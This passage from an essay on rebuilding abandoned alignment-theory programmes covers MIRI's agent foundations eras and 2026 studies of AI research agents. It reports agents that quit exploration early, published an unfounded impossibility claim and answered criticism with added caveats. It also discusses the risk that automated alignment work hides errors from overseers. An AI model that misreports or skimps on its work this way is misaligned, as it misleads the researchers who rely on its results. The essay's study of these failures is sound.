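| Second proof of the classification | Yes | Hundreds of papers | A shrinking group of experts | Proof |
| Fogbank | Yes | Few records | Almost nobody | Comparison with the original |
| Alignment theory | Unknown | Papers, forum posts, some private notes | Most former members | None agreed |

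A small calculation shows how the last three work together. Suppose that a lost process involved ten choices that nobody wrote down, each with three plausible options. Someone who can check each choice as they make it needs at most 30 trials. Someone who can test only the finished product may need as many as

$$3^{10} = 59{,}049.$$

Suppose a lost process depended on ten choices, each with three options. If a retired colleague remembers six of the choices, or an old notebook records them, the number of combinations to try falls from $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ to $3^4 = 81$. These numbers are invented, and skilled people do much better than trying every combination. But without a way to test the result, no number of trials would be enough, because nobody would know when to stop.

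Knowing that something is possible mostly affects whether people keep trying. The physicists in Harry Collins's sapphire study persevered through months of failure because they believed the Russians had succeeded. The NNSA already knew that its material could exist. Belief without enough evidence can also do harm. In the case of the quasithin groups, people had little reason to finish a proof that they thought somebody had already finished.

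Alignment theory's papers and forum threads are mostly intact, and nearly everyone who worked on agent foundations at MIRI is alive and can be reached by email. Few fields that had to recover lost knowledge started with so many of the original researchers still available.

It does badly on the other two conditions. Nobody has proved that one can build an AI system far more capable than its overseers and have good reason to trust it, so a researcher who gets stuck on an abandoned approach cannot rule out that no solution exists. Even MIRI's leaders could not say why their secret programme had failed, and an outsider repeating it would face the same uncertainty without their experience.

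There is also no agreed test of whether someone has recovered what a theory group meant, except for its theorems. A stranger can check a proof about tiling agents, and an AI system can probably now formalise it in Lean. But Lean would also have accepted the tiling theorem that Abram Demski and his colleagues proved and then found unsatisfying. For now, the nearest thing to a test is to ask the group's former members.

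## Rebuilding an alignment research programme

MIRI's agent foundations research has already changed hands twice. In his online exchange with John Wentworth about MIRI's record, Scott Garrabrant divided the work into three eras and named each after the person at its centre:

- the Eliezer era, from 2001 to 2013, after Eliezer Yudkowsky
- the Benya era, from 2014 to 2016, after Benya Fallenstein
- the Scott era, from 2017, after Garrabrant himself

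Garrabrant says that nearly all the researchers changed from one era to the next, yet all three groups were studying the same thing, which he calls agency in general. So a theory programme can apparently continue after most of its members have left. He wrote *Embedded Agency* by working backwards from what the Benya era had left behind, so he inherited the subject through its papers. But he credits the continuity to the subject itself, which he thinks people arrive at whether or not anyone passes it on to them.

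### Working back from problems to reasons

Garrabrant looked for the main reason to care about MIRI's existing research problems, and three of those problems show how a common reason can emerge.

- In the tiling problem, an agent has to trust a successor that reasons in the same formal theory, and Löb's theorem gets in the way.
- In the problem of the \$5 and \$10 notes, a program has to consider an action that it can prove it will not take.
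- In the grain of truth problem, two agents try to predict each other. Each needs the other among the hypotheses it considers, although the other is as complicated as it is.

All three difficulties disappear if the agent is outside the thing it reasons about and bigger than it. An agent with a stronger theory than its successor can approve that successor. A program that cannot read its own code cannot be misled by a proof about its own choice. An agent with far more computing power than its opponent can hold a complete model of that opponent. Textbook decision theory implicitly assumes the agent is in this position, like someone playing a video game. Real agents are inside the game, and *Embedded Agency* presents the old problems as consequences of that fact. A reader who understands why these problems arise can find new ones of the same kind, which a list of theorems would not help with.

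Garrabrant had advantages that an outsider with the same papers would lack. He was the lead author of MIRI's 2016 paper on logical induction, which he wrote with Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor and others, so he had worked with people from the Benya era before his own began. Yudkowsky and Soares were still at MIRI, and so was Fallenstein in 2017, when the secret programme was starting. Garrabrant does not say whom he consulted, but he could have asked the people who posed the problems whether he had understood them, without first having to find them or persuade them to talk.

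It is hard to tell whether Garrabrant recovered the original reasons or supplied better ones, because more than one framing fits the same papers. He acknowledged that he could have found a pattern about agency in general even if the ideas came from thinking about AI. As evidence against this, he cited MIRI's willingness to study unrealistic proof-based agents, but researchers who thought a safe AI would actually use proofs would also have had reason to study them. He also allowed that early MIRI may have leaned towards agents that act as a single unit, whereas he now thinks one has to understand distributed systems too.

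The original purpose of the work hardly matters to someone who just wants to continue the research, because *Embedded Agency* is useful to them if it makes the problems intelligible. It matters a good deal when deciding what the old work proved. The tiling papers fell well short if they were meant to produce guarantees for a self-modifying AI, but they may have done what MIRI wanted if they were a tractable example for learning about agents in general.

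This kind of reconstruction also recovers only the reasons behind work that people kept, because a discarded definition leaves no problem from which to infer a reason.

### Whether the subject leads people back to it

Garrabrant's other explanation would make this less worrying. If agency is a natural topic, in the sense that people who think hard about the right questions keep arriving at it, then closing a group delays the work, but someone else will eventually take it up.

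Wentworth objected that MIRI had mostly not aimed at a general theory, and that even *Embedded Agency* began from MIRI's existing problems. This suggests a different explanation for the continuity of its research. Each era may have inherited a list of problems from the one before through MIRI's papers.

Both men saw the work change direction. By Garrabrant's account, agent foundations concentrated on reflection in 2014, then on embeddedness, then on abstraction, which Wentworth was already studying. The two programmes may have converged on an important topic, or they may have influenced each other, as they had plenty of opportunity to do by then. Garrabrant believed that Wentworth regarded *Embedded Agency* as especially close to his own agenda, and Wentworth listed MIRI's team first among the people whose work his plan relied on.

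How much their agreement proves depends on how likely they were to agree anyway. In terms of odds, agreement favours the "natural topic" explanation by a factor of

$$\frac{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{natural topic})}{P(\text{agree} \mid \text{not natural})}.$$

Suppose that two people who have read the same essays would settle on similar questions 90% of the time if the topic is natural and 70% of the time if it is not. Their agreement then multiplies the odds that the topic is natural by only about 1.3. For two people who had never read each other's work, the figures might be 50% and 5%, and the factor would be 10. These numbers are invented, but they show why agreement between people who haven't read each other's work would be better evidence. Tomonaga Sin-itiro's work in physics is closer to the second case. He reached a method much like Julian Schwinger's while the war cut him off from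 American physicists. Agent foundations has no equally clean example. When Gillen and his teammates stumbled on the reasons for MIRI's older work in 2023, they were working at MIRI with Soares as their mentor.

Wentworth conceded that if he had started out expecting reflection to be the main bottleneck, his work would have looked a lot more like MIRI's. Two capable people who broadly endorse each other's research can therefore fail to converge because of one early judgement about which part is hard. Members of a theory group know such judgements but seldom write them down.

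The two also agreed that the routes are not symmetrical. Wentworth expected that a real solution to the tiling problem would also provide much of a general theory of agency, and he would be suspicious of one that did not. But he thought one could understand a bacterium as an agent without fully understanding a human. A successor who began with simple agents might therefore make good progress for years without encountering MIRI's problems about self-trust, which are the ones most directly concerned with AI systems that build other AI systems.

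Even on Garrabrant's view, the subject would lead people back to the question but not to the same methods. He did not think that his methods, Yudkowsky's and Fallenstein's were closer to one another than to Wentworth's. He suggested that proof-based agents might be the most fruitful model for someone with Fallenstein's skills but not for someone with his own. He made an exception for colleagues such as Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, with whom he had been "practicing working together". Shared methods came from working together, and a newcomer who rediscovered the question would have to develop new ones.

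### AI that proves and conjectures

A successor today has help from AI that Garrabrant did not have. AFFINE's organisers, who expect AI to do well on well-specified problems and badly where no framing exists yet, quoted Demski's remark about Claude 4.8 and a tipping point. The remark is more guarded in its original context, *What comes with cheap math?*, where Demski first admits that the work may not have been faster than research without AI. Working with the model shifted his attention from the mathematics towards intuitions. Checking the results in Lean had several times exposed big gaps between what the model claimed and what it had verified.

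Mathematicians have reported a similar change. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI systems now sometimes formulate a conjecture, prove it and check the proof with very little human involvement. Anthropic (2026) describes a physics result in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro guessed a general formula from a pattern in a few simple cases, and another version of the model proved it after about 12 hours. The physicists identified the problem, set up the framework and verified the answer. Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, reports OpenAI's claim that an unreleased model solved ten long-stalled problems for less than \$2,000 each, but notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

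These are well-posed problems, but someone rebuilding a programme would also need to know what happens when an AI gets a research question and has to decide for itself what would count as progress.

### Agents on other people's questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a machine-learning paper that was not yet public, then had the paper's authors grade the result as if reviewing it for a conference. They did this with two papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a model is receiving data unlike its training data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, \$3,000 in model credits and additional computing power for experiments.

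The agents did all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The agents' literature reviews impressed both sets of authors, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents went wrong in the middle of the project. Both original authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But one agent, which had planned 42 hours of exploration, settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to the detection problem, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One author called this a "proof by example" fallacy. AI reviewers kept telling the agents the work was not good enough, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half their model credits unspent.

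The paper on the impossible detector is a warning for anyone hoping to use AI to re-examine old theory. It reports a dead end and includes code to reproduce it, but its interpretation of the result is probably wrong. An AI that reviewed a closed group's abandoned ideas in this way could produce hundreds of confident verdicts from weak tests, and later readers would have to work out which to believe.

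The study is small, and its design may have made the agents look worse than they are. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing. The reviewers knew an AI had written the work, and they had already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. A second run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways. The team could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic limits what the model will do in frontier AI research.

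### Agents on alignment problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, got a much better result from the same model. They chose ten faults in language models that public benchmarks can measure, such as sycophancy, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing training methods for a small model. If the untrained model scores $B$ on a benchmark and the trained one scores $S$, with 1 as the best possible score, the method has closed a fraction

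$$c = \frac{S - B}{1 - B}$$

of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over several benchmarks, so neglecting one of them was expensive. Fractions of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.28 but a geometric mean of only 0.2.

The agents made progress on every fault, and the gains carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that had human ideas, usually within a working day. Chen and colleagues do not present this as a fair contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. More surprisingly, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents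 chose their own direction.

In this study, a "direction" was a way of training the model. People had already decided that sycophancy was a problem, what behaviour counted as sycophancy and which tests would measure it. Those decisions are most of the work in a conceptual programme, so the study does not show that human judgement about direction no longer matters. Chen and colleagues also say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

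The agents' behaviour also bears on Garrabrant's argument about convergence. For each fault, they mostly settled on one kind of training method. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own improved answers, building on a well-known earlier paper. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature. The agents are copies of one model and read the same survey, so their agreement is an extreme case of what may have happened to Wentworth and Garrabrant, and it is weak evidence that the method is the natural one.

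Chen and colleagues' five agents worked from a shared archive. Before every experiment, each agent wrote a short paper explaining its method and reasons, which it could not change after seeing the result. The system then posted the paper, code and score to a forum that all the agents could read. This solves a problem with human retrospectives, in which people can tidy up their reasons afterwards. In a comparison on sycophancy, agents without the forum closed 17% of the gap and agents with it closed 23%. Agents without a literature survey closed 21%, against 29% for agents with one. Each figure comes from a single run, and the complete system's two scores, 23% and 29%, differ by as much as the forum's apparent benefit, so that benefit could easily be noise.

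Nobody appears to have published a similar test with an archive of human discussion, such as the Alignment Forum. The agents' forum was easier to learn from because every entry had working code and a score that meant the same thing to everyone. A 2015 thread about corrigibility has neither, and its most important comment may be a brief doubt raised by someone who understood the problem.

### Whether models choose as researchers do

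Two studies from November 2026 looked at choice more directly. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave language models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, had them write more than 90,000 research proposals, and compared these with the papers people in those fields published in 2026.

They split each idea into the type of contribution, the problem, the motivation, the approach and the research plan. Agreement on a rare feature counted for more. A part of the idea on which a fraction $p$ of human papers agree with some similar human paper had the weight

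$$w = -\log_2 p,$$

so a part with $p = 1/2$ counts 1 and a part with $p = 1/16$ counts 4. By this measure, human papers match one another only 10.5% to 13.9% of the time, depending on the field. The models' proposals reached about 18% of that human level. They matched the human papers far more often on problems and motivations than on approaches and plans. Richer information about the field and many more proposals did not close the gap.

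This complicates the organisers' view that framing will be the scarce skill. In these fields, the models found the questions more easily than they found a workable way to approach them, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents showed roughly the same pattern. However, all four fields have thousands of papers in which people say what they think is worth doing. A model can pick up a popular direction from that literature, but the best directions in alignment theory may never have been popular. The measure also rewards agreement with a community. Zhong and colleagues checked whether the unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, and blinded expert reviewers rated them worst. But a proposal like the 2013 tiling paper would have matched almost nothing in the machine learning of 2014.

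In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) gave models a project's goal and results, then two possible next steps, one from the project's own authors and one from a similar paper. Someone rebuilding a programme from a closed group's last paper faces much the same question. Trehan and Chopra showed each of 80 pairs in both orders and counted a model as agreeing with the authors only if it chose their step both times. Random choices would agree 25% of the time. Eight models agreed on 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs and consistently preferred the other step on 15.0% to 36.2%.

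The original researchers' choice is not necessarily the better one, and people did not reliably agree with it. In a small pilot, ten participants chose it 61% of the time, when random choices would have matched it half the time. They saw each pair only once, so this figure is not comparable with the models' figures. A more telling result for reconstruction is that the models kept most of their earlier disagreements even when Trehan and Chopra asked them to predict what the original researchers would do. A model that cannot predict a group's next move from its latest results probably has not recovered the group's judgement.

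### Errors that nobody notices

Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed in ways that experts could see. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that failures could also go unnoticed, because alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. An automated programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither the humans nor other AI systems notice, leaving researchers confident in a safety argument that was wrong. This could happen even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone.

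A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research gave an example of how experiments can fail to reveal a missing idea. Some sources put the time nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals at about one millisecond, and others at ten. Repeating both measurements would confirm both numbers. The commenter thinks the shorter one actually measures how quickly the chemical drifts away, and that whoever reported it tacitly assumed that reabsorption was the cause. Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once somebody had proposed it. The commenter answered that people can usually check an AI's claim that something is missing but have no way to check its claim that nothing is missing.

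Carlsmith expects companies to work on this because ordinary science needs the same kind of thinking, but he sees the more philosophical parts of alignment as harder. A closed theory group would be missed most in those parts. A former member might notice at once that an AI's reconstruction of the group's work had left out the reason for the project. Without a former member, readers have only the archive and the AI's assurance that the reconstruction is complete.

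### If theorems become cheap

Suppose AI makes it much faster to prove theorems again but does not help much with choosing problems. Say that rebuilding a programme would otherwise take 100 months of work, with 50 spent on proofs and code and 50 on deciding what to prove and whether the results answer the question. If AI made the proofs and code ten times faster, the total would fall to 55 months, 91% of it spent on judgement. Even if proofs and code took no time, rebuilding would still take 50 months.

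A group that is about to close should spend its last weeks recording why it wanted a theorem, which definitions it rejected and what result would have satisfied it. This would help a successor far more than a finished write-up of the theorem, which would add little if the successor could get the proof from a machine in an afternoon. Most theory groups finish the write-up instead, because papers consist mainly of theorems.

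If proofs were easier to produce, each person with the judgement would also become more valuable. A former member who could not continue without colleagues to do the mathematics might now be able to keep a line of research going, and Demski's experience with Claude suggests that this is starting to happen. A programme could continue with fewer of its former members, but losing the last one would be more serious.

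If AI can write good implementations quickly, some abandoned ideas would be worth revisiting. Soares gave poor implementation as one possible cause of the failure of MIRI's secret programme, and someone with the notes could find out how much a better implementation would have helped. MIRI would have to release the notes or do this work itself. A quick failure by an agent like those in Kirgis and colleagues' study would be only weak evidence against the ideas.

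A successor would also have many more theorems to judge. An AI asked for proofs of tiling could produce dozens of theorems like the one that Demski and his colleagues found unsatisfying. Without people who know what the definition was supposed to capture, the successor could mistake them for progress.

Nobody yet knows whether skill at choosing problems will stay scarce in alignment theory, because the 2026 studies all used empirical fields or problems with a score. Resolution's agent foundations team could test this with a shadow evaluation, giving an agent one of the team's unpublished questions and judging whether it understood why the question matters and what would count as an answer. Running the test once with the Alignment Forum's archive and once without would also give a first measurement of how much the archive helps a successor. That measurement would probably be too low, since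 much of the forum is likely in the models' training data.
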